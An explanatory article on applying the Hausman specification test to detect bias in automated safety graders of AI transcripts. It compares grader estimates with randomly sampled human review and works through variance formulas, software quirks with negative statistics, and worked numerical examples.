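# Testing automated safety graders for bias with a Hausman comparison against human review

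## Automated grades, human grades and bias in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model behaves unsafely. Evaluators give the model a large set of prompts or tasks and grade each response as safe or unsafe. There are usually more responses than people can read, so an automated grader grades all of them and people grade a sample. If the automated grader tends to label too many or too few responses unsafe, the reported rate of unsafe behavior will be too high or too low. A Hausman test, a statistical method from econometrics, can check for this bias. It compares a precise estimate that may be biased with a noisier one that analysts are prepared to trust, and checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

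### From transcripts to an unsafe rate

Each grade applies to one transcript, which consists of a prompt or task and the tested model's response. Transcripts are free text, so they have to be turned into data before anything can be counted. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide whose contributors include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how language models do this by scanning the logs for a given behaviour. In the simplest case, each transcript gets a single label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and the average of the labels is the proportion of transcripts labelled unsafe. If 2,300 of 10,000 transcripts are labelled 1, the rate is 23%.

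In red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output, the same quantity is usually called the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported it. For grading, 39 of the 76 papers used specialised safety classifiers and 35 used language models as judges, often in combination. Only 13 used human annotation. Developers also rely on automated grading. The AI company Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, and in September it reported a slight regression on the audit for another model, Mythos 5.1. A small bias in the grading could create or hide a slight difference like this between two models.

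Automated grading is attractive mainly because it saves time and money. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which non-expert human graders took about five hours to grade 47 student essays and about four hours to grade 48 answers to biology questions. The best automated grader did at least as well at less than a thousandth of the cost. Safety transcripts may be quicker or slower to read than essays, but at the pilot's pace one person would need between 830 and 1,060 hours to grade 10,000 transcripts, or roughly half a working year. A sample of 400 would take about a week.

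Some evaluations produce far more than 10,000 responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined one attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts at a single harmful request. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used a commercial labelling service for another 4,272. But they sent human readers only the responses that an automated grader had already flagged.

Human reviewers therefore tend to check only a small share of the automated grades. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that answer from retrieved documents, a language model scored 6,920 responses and two people checked 100. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, accepts that manual review is not always feasible at scale and advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative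 sample. The guidance is mostly about capability tests, but this advice also applies to safety tests. The sample needs to be representative because people who read only flagged transcripts can find false alarms but not the unsafe responses that the grader failed to flag.

### Four hundred transcripts with two grades each

In a hypothetical evaluation, an automated grader labels all 10,000 transcripts and marks 2,300 as unsafe. The evaluators then draw 400 of the transcripts at random for trusted review, which is slow, careful human grading that serves as the reference. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but for now their grades count as correct. These 400 transcripts, each with a human and an automated grade, are the audit sample.

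| | Automated grade: unsafe | Automated grade: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade: unsafe | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Human grade: safe | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The human reviewers label 80 of the 400 as unsafe, or 20%. The automated grader labels 92 of the same 400 as unsafe, or 23%, which matches its rate on the full set.

Let N = 10,000 be the number of transcripts and n = 400 the size of the audit sample. For each transcript, H is the human grade and A the automated grade, each equal to 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The goal is to estimate the unsafe rate θ, the share of transcripts that trusted reviewers would label unsafe if they read them all. The human-only estimate is the average of H over the audit sample (20%), and the automated estimate is the average of A over all N transcripts (23%). A corrected estimate adds the average of H − A in the audit sample to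 the automated estimate. That average is −3 points, so the corrected estimate is 23% − 3 points = 20%.

The automated grader's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe transcripts that it labels unsafe, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of truly safe transcripts that it labels safe, here 300 of 320, or 93.75%.

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value. If θ is 20% and the automated estimate averages 23%, its bias is +3 percentage points. Variance measures how widely an estimate scatters around its average across repetitions. For a share computed from n randomly drawn transcripts, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. For the human-only estimate, this is 0.2 × 0.8 / 400 = 0.0004. The standard error is the square root of the variance, here 0.02, or 2 percentage points. About 95 out of 100 such samples would give a human rate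 within two standard errors (4 points) of the true value.

This scatter exists even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it comes from random sampling, since a different 400 transcripts would contain a different number of unsafe ones. The automated estimate varies much less. Its standard error is about 0.4 points if the 10,000 transcripts are a random sample of what the tested model would produce, and grading more transcripts costs little.

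An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. The human-only estimate converges to θ, so it is consistent. With 40,000 reviews instead of 400, its standard error would fall from 2 points to 0.2. An automated estimate with a bias of 3 points converges to a value 3 points away from θ. A million transcripts would shrink its standard error to about 0.04 points but would not reduce the bias.

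An estimate is efficient if it is consistent and has the smallest variance attainable under the stated assumptions. A rate estimated from only 100 of the 400 human reviews would still be consistent, but its standard error would be 4 points instead of 2, so it would not be efficient. If the analyst may assume that the automated grades are free of bias, all 10,000 of them become usable, and even the estimate from all 400 human reviews is far from efficient.

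### Why an accurate grader can be biased and an inaccurate one unbiased

The automated grader in the example disagrees with the reviewers on 28 of 400 transcripts, so its accuracy is 93%. Its errors are 20 false alarms and 8 misses. Accuracy depends on the sum of these errors, while bias in the rate depends on their difference, which is 12 transcripts, or 3 percentage points. A grader with 14 false alarms and 14 misses would have the same accuracy but would report the same rate as the reviewers.

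Lee and colleagues set out the general relation, for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. Translated to unsafe transcripts, it reads:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

The first term is the false alarms as a share of all transcripts, and the second is the misses as a share of all transcripts. In the example, they are 0.0625 × 0.8 = 5% and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the bias is again 3 percentage points. The bias depends on θ as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

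Errors in opposite directions do sometimes cancel almost exactly in practice. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had a small open language model, Zephyr-7B, label 500 tweets as hate speech or not. The true rate and the model's estimate were both 43.0%, but the model missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. It made 68 errors of each kind, so more than a quarter of its labels were wrong. The match was a coincidence that depended on the prompt, and when Kotte changed the instructions, the model's estimate moved to between 36.6% and 47.0%.

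Wan and colleagues provide a closer parallel to a safety evaluation. They ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers, working alone, had labelled 48 of these responses (4.6%) as successful attacks. The table shows five of the eight graders, with rates and biases computed from their reported error counts.

| Automated grader | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Rate | Bias (points) |
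|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, yes/no, with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 17 | 4.5% | −0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 27 | 3.2% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o judge, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 32 | 4.6% | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 80 | 5.6% | +1.0 |

Ranking graders by accuracy would be a poor way to choose one for estimating an attack success rate. Llama Guard 3 makes fewer errors than the 1–5 judge but overstates the rate by about a third. The 1–5 judge's estimate is exactly right, even though it misses one in three successful attacks. OpenAI Moderation is by far the least accurate of the five graders, but it is less biased than Llama Guard 3.

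The reverse case, in which a grader makes few errors but all in the same direction, is probably more worrying for safety work because high accuracy tends to reassure people. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model judged whether generated text asserted that a patient had a sensitive diagnosis, and a human annotator independently graded 300 of the outputs. The judge gave 51 positive verdicts, of which 19 were false, and missed no positive cases. It was therefore right about whether an output was positive about 94% of the time, slightly better than the grader in the running example, but it reported 51 cases where the annotator found 32.

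The problem is worse when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the automated labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The labeller would catch 900 of the 1,000 violations in a million items and add 999 false alarms. It would overestimate the violation rate by 90%, even though almost 99.9% of its labels would be correct.

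Agreement rates, the usual evidence that a grader works, don't show whether its errors lean in one direction. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the automated grades agreed with one annotator on 96 of the 100 checked examples and with the other on 95. The bias among those examples is therefore at most 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction, but these figures are also compatible with no bias. Readers need separate counts of false alarms and misses to tell whether the grader is biased.

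Errors that cancel can be acceptable when the goal is to estimate a rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, bases its estimates on the point that measuring prevalence does not require classifying every item correctly. But a grader like Kotte's would be a bad tool for picking out which transcripts need attention. Errors that cancel across a whole dataset also may not cancel within subsets of it. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the 1–5 judge that matched the pooled rate gave both Llama models 4.6%, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Errors can also stop cancelling when the subject matter changes, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found language-model judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

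### Three points of bias, or three points of chance

In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether human and automated graders disagree at random or in a consistent pattern. They list patterns that other researchers have found, including a preference for longer answers and for text from the grader's own model. For an unsafe rate, the narrower question is whether false alarms outnumber misses in general or only in the transcripts that the evaluators happened to draw.

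Statisticians test for bias by starting with a null hypothesis, a specific claim that they assume provisionally and then check against the data. Here the null hypothesis is that there is no bias, meaning that automated and human grades have the same average on these transcripts and the true gap is 0 points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. When Wan and colleagues compared their two Llama models using human labels (4.2% against 5.0%), the p-value was 0.66, so two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about two times in three. Analysts conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A large p-value does not prove the null hypothesis, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference.

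In the running example, the grader's 20 false alarms and 8 misses produce a gap of 3 points. Another sample of 400 transcripts might have produced 15 and 13, a gap too small to cause concern. A 3-point gap looks unremarkable next to the human-only estimate's standard error of 2 points, but both graders read the same 400 transcripts, so that standard error may not be the right comparison. If the gap is chance, the evaluators can report 23% with a standard error of less than half a point. If it is bias, the grader overstates the unsafe rate by roughly a seventh, and grading another 100,000 transcripts with it would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

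## How Hausman's test works

To judge whether a 3-point gap between automated and human grades is large, we need to know how much the gap would vary from one sample to the next. The standard errors of the two estimates aren't enough to calculate this, because estimates computed from overlapping data tend to be correlated. Economists faced the same problem when they compared a precise but possibly biased estimate with a safer, noisier one.

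James Durbin proposed such a comparison in 1954 for data with measurement error in one variable. De-Min Wu worked out further versions in 1973. Hausman (1976) turned the idea into a general method with a simple formula in an MIT working paper, *Specification Tests in Econometrics*. Economists usually cite the version published under the same title in *Econometrica* (Hausman, 1978), which had more than 4,000 citations by late 2018. Some textbooks call the method the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test.

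No published work appears to have applied a test named after Hausman to automated safety graders. A closely related framework, from Dubois and colleagues, is a Bayesian regression with the type of grader (human or automated) as an explanatory variable.

Hausman's test checks an assumption by comparing two estimates of the same quantity. The null hypothesis is that the assumption holds, in which case both estimates are consistent and one is efficient. If the assumption fails, the more precise estimate converges to a wrong value while the other remains consistent. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence against the assumption.

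### Least squares against instrumental variables

In the classic case, economists want to measure the effect of one thing on another, such as how much a training course raises wages. Suppose they have data on 400 workers, half of whom took the course. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, here compares the average wages of workers who took the course with those of workers who did not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike, on average, in everything else that affects wages. Hausman's example of a hidden difference is "spunk", an unobserved trait that affects people's education and separately affects their earnings. If workers with more spunk are more likely to take the course, least squares will overstate its effect.

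One way around this is to use an instrumental variable, which influences who takes the course but has no other connection with wages. A lottery for places would qualify. Suppose 60% of the winners take the course, and 40% of the losers get in another way. Winners and losers have the same amount of spunk on average, so a difference in their average wages must come from the extra 20 percentage points of attendance. If winners earn 20 cents an hour more, the course raises wages by 20 cents / 0.2, or $1 an hour.

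The drawback is a loss of precision, since dividing by 0.2 multiplies the random error by five. If the other influences on wages have a standard deviation of $1 an hour, the standard error is 10 cents for least squares and 50 cents for instrumental variables. An economist who trusts the least squares assumption would much rather use least squares. (The lottery is an invented illustration, but the proportions and the $1 effect match a simulation that Woutersen and Hausman (2018) ran for *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*.)

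### Why the variances subtract

Let b₀ be the efficient estimate (least squares) and b₁ the estimate that is consistent either way (instrumental variables). The test uses the contrast between them, q = b₁ − b₀. In general, the variance of a difference is

V(q) = V(b₁) + V(b₀) − 2 × Cov(b₀, b₁)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two estimates move together from sample to sample. The covariance can be awkward to work out. Hausman's main result makes this unnecessary.

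If the null hypothesis is true, an efficient estimate is uncorrelated with its difference from any other consistent estimate. Here, an estimate is efficient if it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit on variance. This lemma also requires both estimates to be approximately normally distributed in large samples. Hausman noted in his 1978 article that the statistician R. A. Fisher had already stated a version of it for a single parameter.

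The proof is by contradiction. Suppose b₀ and q did have some covariance C other than zero. An analyst could then build a new estimate by mixing in a little of the contrast:

b₂ = b₀ + r × q

where r is any fixed number. Under the null hypothesis, b₀ and b₁ both center on the true value, so q centers on zero and b₂ also centers on the true value, whatever r is. The variance of the new estimate is

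V(b₂) = V(b₀) + 2rC + r²V(q)

When r is close to zero, r² is much closer to zero, so the term 2rC determines whether V(b₂) is above or below V(b₀). If C is not zero, a small r with the opposite sign to C makes the variance fall. Then b₂ would be a consistent estimate with a smaller variance than b₀, which is impossible because b₀ is efficient, so C must be zero.

For example, suppose V(b₀) is 0.01, V(q) is 0.24 and C is 0.012. The best choice of r is then −C/V(q), or −0.05, which reduces the variance from 0.01 to 0.0094. An estimate whose variance can be reduced this way is not efficient.

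The variance formula follows in one step. Since b₁ = b₀ + q and the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up: V(b₁) = V(b₀) + V(q). Rearranged, this is

V(q) = V(b₁) − V(b₀)

The noisier estimate contains all the random error of the efficient one plus some unrelated error of its own, so only that extra error remains in the difference between them. For the training course, V(q) is 0.50² − 0.10² = 0.24, which gives a standard error of 49 cents.

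That is barely different from the 50 cents for instrumental variables alone, but the formula matters a great deal when the two estimates are about equally precise. In the working paper, Hausman analyzed the wages of 629 male high school graduates over six years. He compared random effects, which assumes that permanent differences between people are unrelated to the explanatory variables and is efficient if that is true, with fixed effects, which gives each person a separate baseline and does not need the assumption. The estimated wage loss after a year with unemployment was about 2.8% with random effects and about 0.4% with fixed effects, each with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.2 points, and a gap of 2.35 points would be unremarkable. Using his formula, with the same estimate of background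 noise for both variances, Hausman got a standard error of 0.69 points, which makes the gap 3.4 standard errors.

At the other extreme, V(b₀) may be small enough to leave out. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) builds a Hausman-type test for two methods of tracing the effects of economic shocks. One method's error shrinks so much faster than the other's that the test uses only the variance of the slower one.

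### The test statistic

For a single quantity, such as the effect of the course or an unsafe rate, the statistic is the squared contrast divided by its variance:

H = q² / V(q)

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, H follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. H then exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples, so analysts who use the conventional threshold reject the null hypothesis above that value. H is above 3.84 when the contrast is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

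Suppose least squares gives $1.80 for the training course and instrumental variables give $1.00. The contrast is −$0.80 and H is 0.64 / 0.24 = 2.67, with a p-value of about 0.10. The test does not reject, even though one estimate is almost double the other.

When an analyst compares several coefficients at once, q becomes a list of contrasts and V(q) a matrix of their variances and covariances. The statistic is then

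H = q′V(q)⁻¹q

which combines the contrasts into one number, allowing for how precise each one is and how they move together. It has as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients, provided that V(q) can be inverted. Hausman's wage equation had ten coefficients. In a version of the statistic divided by ten, the result was 12.99, against a threshold of 2.32 at the 1% level, and Hausman concluded that the random effects assumption was wrong for these data.

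### What the test assumes

The estimate b₁ must be consistent whether or not the null hypothesis is true, and nothing in the calculation checks this. If the lottery winners had also received a pay rise, the instrumental variables estimate would be biased, and the test could reject even though least squares was consistent. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) shows formally that bias in b₁ can drive the test's power. In a safety audit, the human grades would have to meet this consistency condition.

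The estimate b₀ has to be efficient under the null hypothesis. Otherwise the lemma fails, and the variance of the difference between the two estimates no longer equals the difference between their variances. According to *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, the test therefore examines the whole model under which b₀ is efficient, though textbooks often leave this implicit. A rejection may then have a different cause from the one the analyst had in mind. Hausman acknowledged this for systems of several equations, where a rejection shows only that something is wrong somewhere in the system.

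The efficiency assumption fails easily in practice. The manual for the Stata command *hausman* warns that weighted or clustered data (such as repeated observations on the same households) violate it, and the command will not run on such data unless the user forces it. In the manual's example on health insurance choice, the statistic comes out at −0.18, even though a chi-squared variable cannot be negative. The subtraction V(b₁) − V(b₀) is guaranteed to give a valid variance only in large samples, and this dataset had just 45 uninsured people. The manual adds that the test fails this way fairly often. The next section covers whether an automated grader's estimate would be efficient if the grader were unbiased.

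Finally, both estimates must be of the same quantity. If the course helps some workers more than others, least squares and instrumental variables can average its effect over different groups, so the two estimates may differ even if neither is mistaken. An audit would break this condition if people reviewed only the transcripts the automated grader had flagged, while the automated estimate covered all transcripts.

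### When the test does not reject

In his 1978 article, Hausman warned against reading too much into a result that is not significant. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. If the power is low even for a difference large enough to matter, he wrote, then "not much information has been provided by the test." A small contrast is good evidence that the two estimates agree only if its standard error is also small, because a large standard error leaves open the possibility of a serious bias.

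Woutersen and Hausman's simulation shows how low the power can be. In one version, hidden influences push the least squares estimate toward $1.80, while instrumental variables remain centered on the true effect of $1. At the 5% level, the Hausman test rejected in 13% of samples with 200 observations, 19% of samples with 400 and 32% of samples with 800. With 400 observations, in other words, it missed an 80% overstatement about four times in five. (The hidden influences also made wages noisier, so the contrast had a larger standard error than the 49 cents calculated above.)

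Hausman's working paper applies the test to Klein Model I, a small model of the US economy with three equations fitted to annual data from 1920 to 1941. Hausman compared a method that estimates the equations jointly, and is efficient if all of them are right, with a method that estimates them one at a time, so that a mistake in one does not spread to the others. The model passed, with a statistic of 12.71 against an expected value of 12 under the null hypothesis. But economists already knew that a different test rejected some of the model's restrictions, and Hausman found the standard errors so large that the comparison could not show whether the estimates differed because of a faulty model or by chance.

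For a single quantity, the test's power depends on the size of the true gap relative to the standard error of the contrast. Hausman therefore advised choosing a comparison estimate that is reasonably precise and that will move away from b₀ if the suspected problem exists. The second condition matters because some faults shift both estimates by the same amount. Hausman and White, in the encyclopedia entry *Hausman Tests*, credit Alberto Holly with pointing out in 1982 that the test can miss such faults. More data would not help, because the contrast would still converge to zero.

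### Doing without the efficiency assumption

Later versions of the test estimate the variance of the contrast directly, so they don't need an efficient estimate. In large samples, many estimates behave like an average of contributions, one from each observation. The analyst can subtract each observation's contribution to b₀ from its contribution to b₁, and the contrast is then the average of these differences. If the observations are independent, the variance of the contrast is the variance of the differences divided by the number of observations. This calculation accounts for the covariance between the estimates without any lemma, and its result cannot be negative. Stata offers a test of this kind for cases where the original fails, and with suitable adjustments it also works for clustered data and surveys.

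The direct method and Hausman's subtraction give the same answer in large samples if b₀ is efficient; otherwise, only the direct method is reliable. Hausman and White also note that the test can detect that the model is wrong even when neither estimate is consistent, as long as the two converge to different values. In that case, the test gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

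## Which estimate plays which part

In an audit of an automated grader, the automated estimate takes the place of least squares and the human-only estimate takes the place of instrumental variables. The null hypothesis is that the grader is unbiased. The contrast q is the human-only estimate minus the automated estimate, which in the running example is 20% − 23%, or −3 percentage points.

The human-only estimate can serve as b₁, the estimate that is consistent either way, because the evaluators drew its 400 transcripts at random. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-generated data in economics, compares a random validation sample to randomized treatment in an experiment. The sample shows how the AI model errs, so researchers don't need to assume anything about how the model produces its labels. An explicit written criterion is what matters to Dell and Rambachan,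 and human grades are useful because other people can check whether the grades follow it, even if people are not better judges than machines in general.

A second, stronger AI model could not safely replace the human reviewers as the source of comparison grades, although it would be cheaper. Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that leading models tend to err on the same items, and that more capable models err more alike. If both graders mistake fictional violence for a real threat, both their rates rise and the contrast between them stays near zero.

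The automated estimate serves as b₀. It converges to the share of transcripts that the grader would label unsafe, which equals θ only if the null hypothesis is true. *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem in medical research, where machine predictions often fill in for missing diagnoses. It warns that relying on predictions alone can leave researchers "more confident in the wrong answers," because the resulting estimates can be biased but very precise.

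Hausman's b₀ also has to be efficient, and here the parallel with least squares is weaker. Least squares and instrumental variables analyze the same wages, but the automated and human-only estimates use different grades. The human grades may therefore contain information about the unsafe rate that the automated grades lack, even if the automated grader is unbiased. Estima, which makes the statistics program RATS, says in its manual that Hausman's subtraction is valid only if one estimate is efficient and the other uses the same information or less.

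The automated estimate is precise only because N is large. Suppose θ is 20% and a grader labels a random 20% of transcripts unsafe without reading them. This grader would be unbiased, and with 10,000 transcripts its estimate would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, about the same as for the grader in the example.

### The variance of the contrast

H now stands for the test statistic, so Y is the human grade of a transcript and f is the automated grade. Their variances across transcripts are σ_Y² and σ_f², and their covariance is σ_Yf. For yes/no grades, the covariance is the share of transcripts that both graders label unsafe, minus the product of the shares that each labels unsafe. In the audit sample this is 72/400 − 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.134.

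The human-only estimate is an average of n grades, so its variance is σ_Y²/n. The variance of the automated estimate is σ_f²/N. Both formulas assume that the transcripts are independent draws from the tested model's output and that the grader was fixed before the audit. If the evaluators had adjusted the grader's prompt until it matched these 400 human grades, the gap would be smaller on these transcripts than on others.

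The two estimates also covary, because the 400 audited transcripts are among the 10,000. Pairing every human grade with every automated grade gives n × N pairs. Grades of different transcripts are independent, so only the n pairs in which both grades belong to the same transcript contribute, and each contributes σ_Yf. Dividing by n and by N, as the averages do, gives a covariance of σ_Yf/N. The variance of the contrast is therefore

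V(q) = σ_Y²/n + σ_f²/N − 2σ_Yf/N

The last term is zero if the human and automated averages come from separate transcripts, because averages from two independent sets have zero covariance (*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns and Machine Learning Imputation*, 2025). Evaluators who compare the 400 human grades with the automated grades of the other 9,600 transcripts should therefore add only the two variances. Gronsbell and colleagues note that most methods for combining human and machine labels assume separate sets.

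Hausman's shortcut would give

V(q) = σ_Y²/n − σ_f²/N

The full formula exceeds the shortcut by 2(σ_f² − σ_Yf)/N, so the two agree only if σ_Yf = σ_f². This condition is the efficiency requirement in another form. *Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data* (2022) restates Hausman's result as a rule that an efficient estimate's variance equals its covariance with any other estimate of the same quantity. Here the variance is σ_f²/N and the covariance is σ_Yf/N.

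In the running example, σ_Yf is 0.134 and σ_f² is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. Because these differ, the automated estimate is not efficient, even if the 3-point gap is pure chance. By the argument behind Hausman's lemma, mixing in a little of the human-only estimate should reduce the variance. A weighted average with 1.1% of the weight on the human-only estimate has a variance about 0.3% lower than the automated estimate alone. This gain is trivial, and the shortcut's error is also small with these sample sizes.

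### Which graders meet the condition

Some graders give a probability that a transcript is unsafe instead of a yes/no label. The score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the transcripts with a score of 30% are unsafe. With a calibrated score, the human grade equals the score plus noise uncorrelated with the score. The covariance between the human grade and the score is therefore the variance of the score, so σ_Yf = σ_f² and the shortcut is correct.

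The grader in the example can be calibrated by replacing its labels with scores. Of the 92 audited transcripts that it labeled unsafe, the reviewers agreed on 72, so "unsafe" becomes a score of 78.3%. Of the 308 that it labeled safe, the reviewers judged 8 unsafe, so "safe" becomes 2.6%. With these scores, σ_f² and σ_Yf are both 0.101.

But this conversion would make the test useless. The average score over all 10,000 transcripts is 0.23 × 78.3% + 0.77 × 2.6% = 20%, which matches the human-only estimate exactly, no matter how biased the original grader was. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends calibrating scores on the human-labeled sample before averaging them, and shows that the result is already a kind of corrected estimate. That is a sensible way to estimate the unsafe rate, but testing the grader requires scores calibrated on other transcripts.

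Calibration also affects the precision of corrected estimates. The recent literature calls this method of correction prediction-powered inference. According to *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), such an estimate has the lowest attainable variance if the predictions are calibrated in a stricter sense. For an average, this means each prediction equals the expected outcome given everything the analyst observes about the item.

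For a yes/no grader, let φ be the share of transcripts that it labels unsafe, and count false alarms and misses as shares of all transcripts. A little algebra then gives

σ_f² − σ_Yf = (1 − φ) × false alarms + φ × misses

In the example this is 0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 2% = 0.043. Neither term can be negative, so a grader that uses both labels meets the condition only if it never makes a mistake. For any other yes/no grader, the shortcut understates the variance of the contrast, and the test rejects too often.

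### How far off the shortcut can be

The shortcut's error is small because it is divided by N, which is much larger than the n in the main part of the variance, σ_Y²/n. With 400 of 10,000 transcripts reviewed, the error is 0.0000086 on a variance of about 0.0004, or roughly 2%. Even for the grader that labels transcripts at random, the standard error would be 2.04 points by the full formula and 1.96 by the shortcut.

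The error becomes serious when people review a large share of the transcripts. The table shows this for an unbiased grader with 14 false alarms and 14 misses per 400 transcripts, when the true unsafe rate is 20%. The last column is the probability that a test using the shortcut wrongly rejects at the 5% level.

| Transcripts reviewed, out of 10,000 | Standard error, full formula (points) | Standard error, shortcut (points) | Wrong rejections with the shortcut |
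|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 5.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 6.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 8,000 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0 | Undefined |

When people grade every transcript and the two rates are equal, the shortcut gives a variance of zero, because σ_Y² and σ_f² depend only on the two rates. The shortcut leaves out how often the graders disagree, which determines how much the gap varies.

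The two rates would rarely be exactly equal in a real dataset. Suppose the reviewers label 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts unsafe and the automated grader labels 1,997. The shortcut gives a test statistic of 5.0 and a p-value of 0.025, so the test rejects because of a difference of three transcripts. The full formula gives that difference a standard error of about 26 transcripts. If the automated grader had labeled 2,003 instead, the shortcut would have given a statistic of −5.0.

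The sign of the shortcut's variance depends on which rate is closer to 50%, where the variance of a yes/no grade is highest. If every transcript is double-graded and both rates are below 50%, the shortcut gives a negative variance whenever the automated grader's rate is higher. In the running example, the variance would turn negative once people had reviewed about 90% of the transcripts.

Safety evaluations sometimes have two grades for every transcript, particularly in small validation studies. In the medical privacy evaluation described earlier, a language-model judge marked 51 of 300 outputs as positive and a human annotator marked 32. If we treat those 300 outputs as the full set, the shortcut gives a variance of −0.00015 and a test statistic of −26. The full formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the 6.3-point gap, which is very strong evidence of bias.

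### What software does with a negative variance

Statistical programs handle this problem in different ways. Their Hausman commands are meant for regression models, but an audit script that copies a program's conventions will handle the problem the same way that program does.

Stata can print the negative statistic with a warning, and its manual suggests that one might read this as strong evidence that the test cannot reject the null hypothesis. EViews, another econometrics program, replaces the statistic with zero. One of its developers explains in the forum thread *hausman test correlated random effects* that the program does this when it cannot compute the statistic, because the estimated variance of the difference is not guaranteed to be valid. A forum post by tresna (2014), *warning at hausman test*, shows EViews output with a statistic of 0.000000 and a p-value of 1.0000 above a one-line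 warning. If someone copied only the numbers into a report, the result would look like a perfect pass.

The plm package in R, by Croissant and Millo, takes the absolute value of the statistic without warning that it was negative (*Hausman Test for Panel Models*). For the privacy judge's −26, Stata would report the negative number with a warning, EViews would report a p-value of 1, and plm would report an overwhelming rejection.

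*The Hausman Test Statistic can be Negative even Asymptotically* (2008) argues that taking the absolute value is an acceptable remedy in finite samples. It also argues that in large samples a negative statistic can occur only if the null hypothesis is false, so it would count as evidence against the efficient estimate. This argument does not apply to yes/no graders, because their estimates are not efficient. The grader that labeled 2,003 transcripts instead of 2,000 would fail the absolute-value version of the test, with a statistic of 5.0, although nothing suggests that it is biased. The article also recommends checking the difference between the variances even when the statistic is positive, which is good advice here because the shortcut can be badly wrong without being negative.

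The full formula avoids these problems. It applies the direct method from the previous section to two averages, so it doesn't need an efficient estimate, and the result cannot be negative if the analyst computes both variances and the covariance from the audit sample. In *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data*, Adkins, Campbell and colleagues (2012) simulated a similar problem, where uneven noise in the data makes least squares inefficient. They found that a test with a directly estimated variance had good properties.

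There is no good reason to use Hausman's subtraction in an audit. It saves the analyst from calculating a covariance, but that calculation needs only one extra number, the count of transcripts that both graders labeled unsafe.

### The test on the running example

With 400 reviews and 10,000 automated grades, the full formula gives

V(q) = 0.16/400 + 0.1771/10,000 − 2 × 0.134/10,000 = 0.000391

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 1.98 points. The test statistic is 0.03² / 0.000391 = 2.30, below the threshold of 3.84, and the p-value is 0.129. The shortcut gives a standard error of 1.96 points and a p-value of 0.125. With either standard error, the test does not reject the hypothesis that the grader is unbiased. An unbiased grader would produce a gap of 3 points or more about one time in eight.

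This is weak evidence that the grader is unbiased. The 95% confidence interval for its bias runs from −0.9 to +6.9 points, so the grader could slightly understate the unsafe rate or overstate it by about a third. The test would have rejected only if the gap had reached 3.9 points.

The calculation so far treats the 10,000 transcripts as a sample of what the tested model would produce. Some evaluators may only want to know the unsafe rate among these transcripts. The automated estimate then has no sampling error, because the grader labeled all of them, and the only uncertainty comes from which 400 the reviewers read. The variance of the contrast becomes σ_Y² × (1/n − 1/N), or 0.000384. The standard error is again 1.96 points, so the conclusion is the same.

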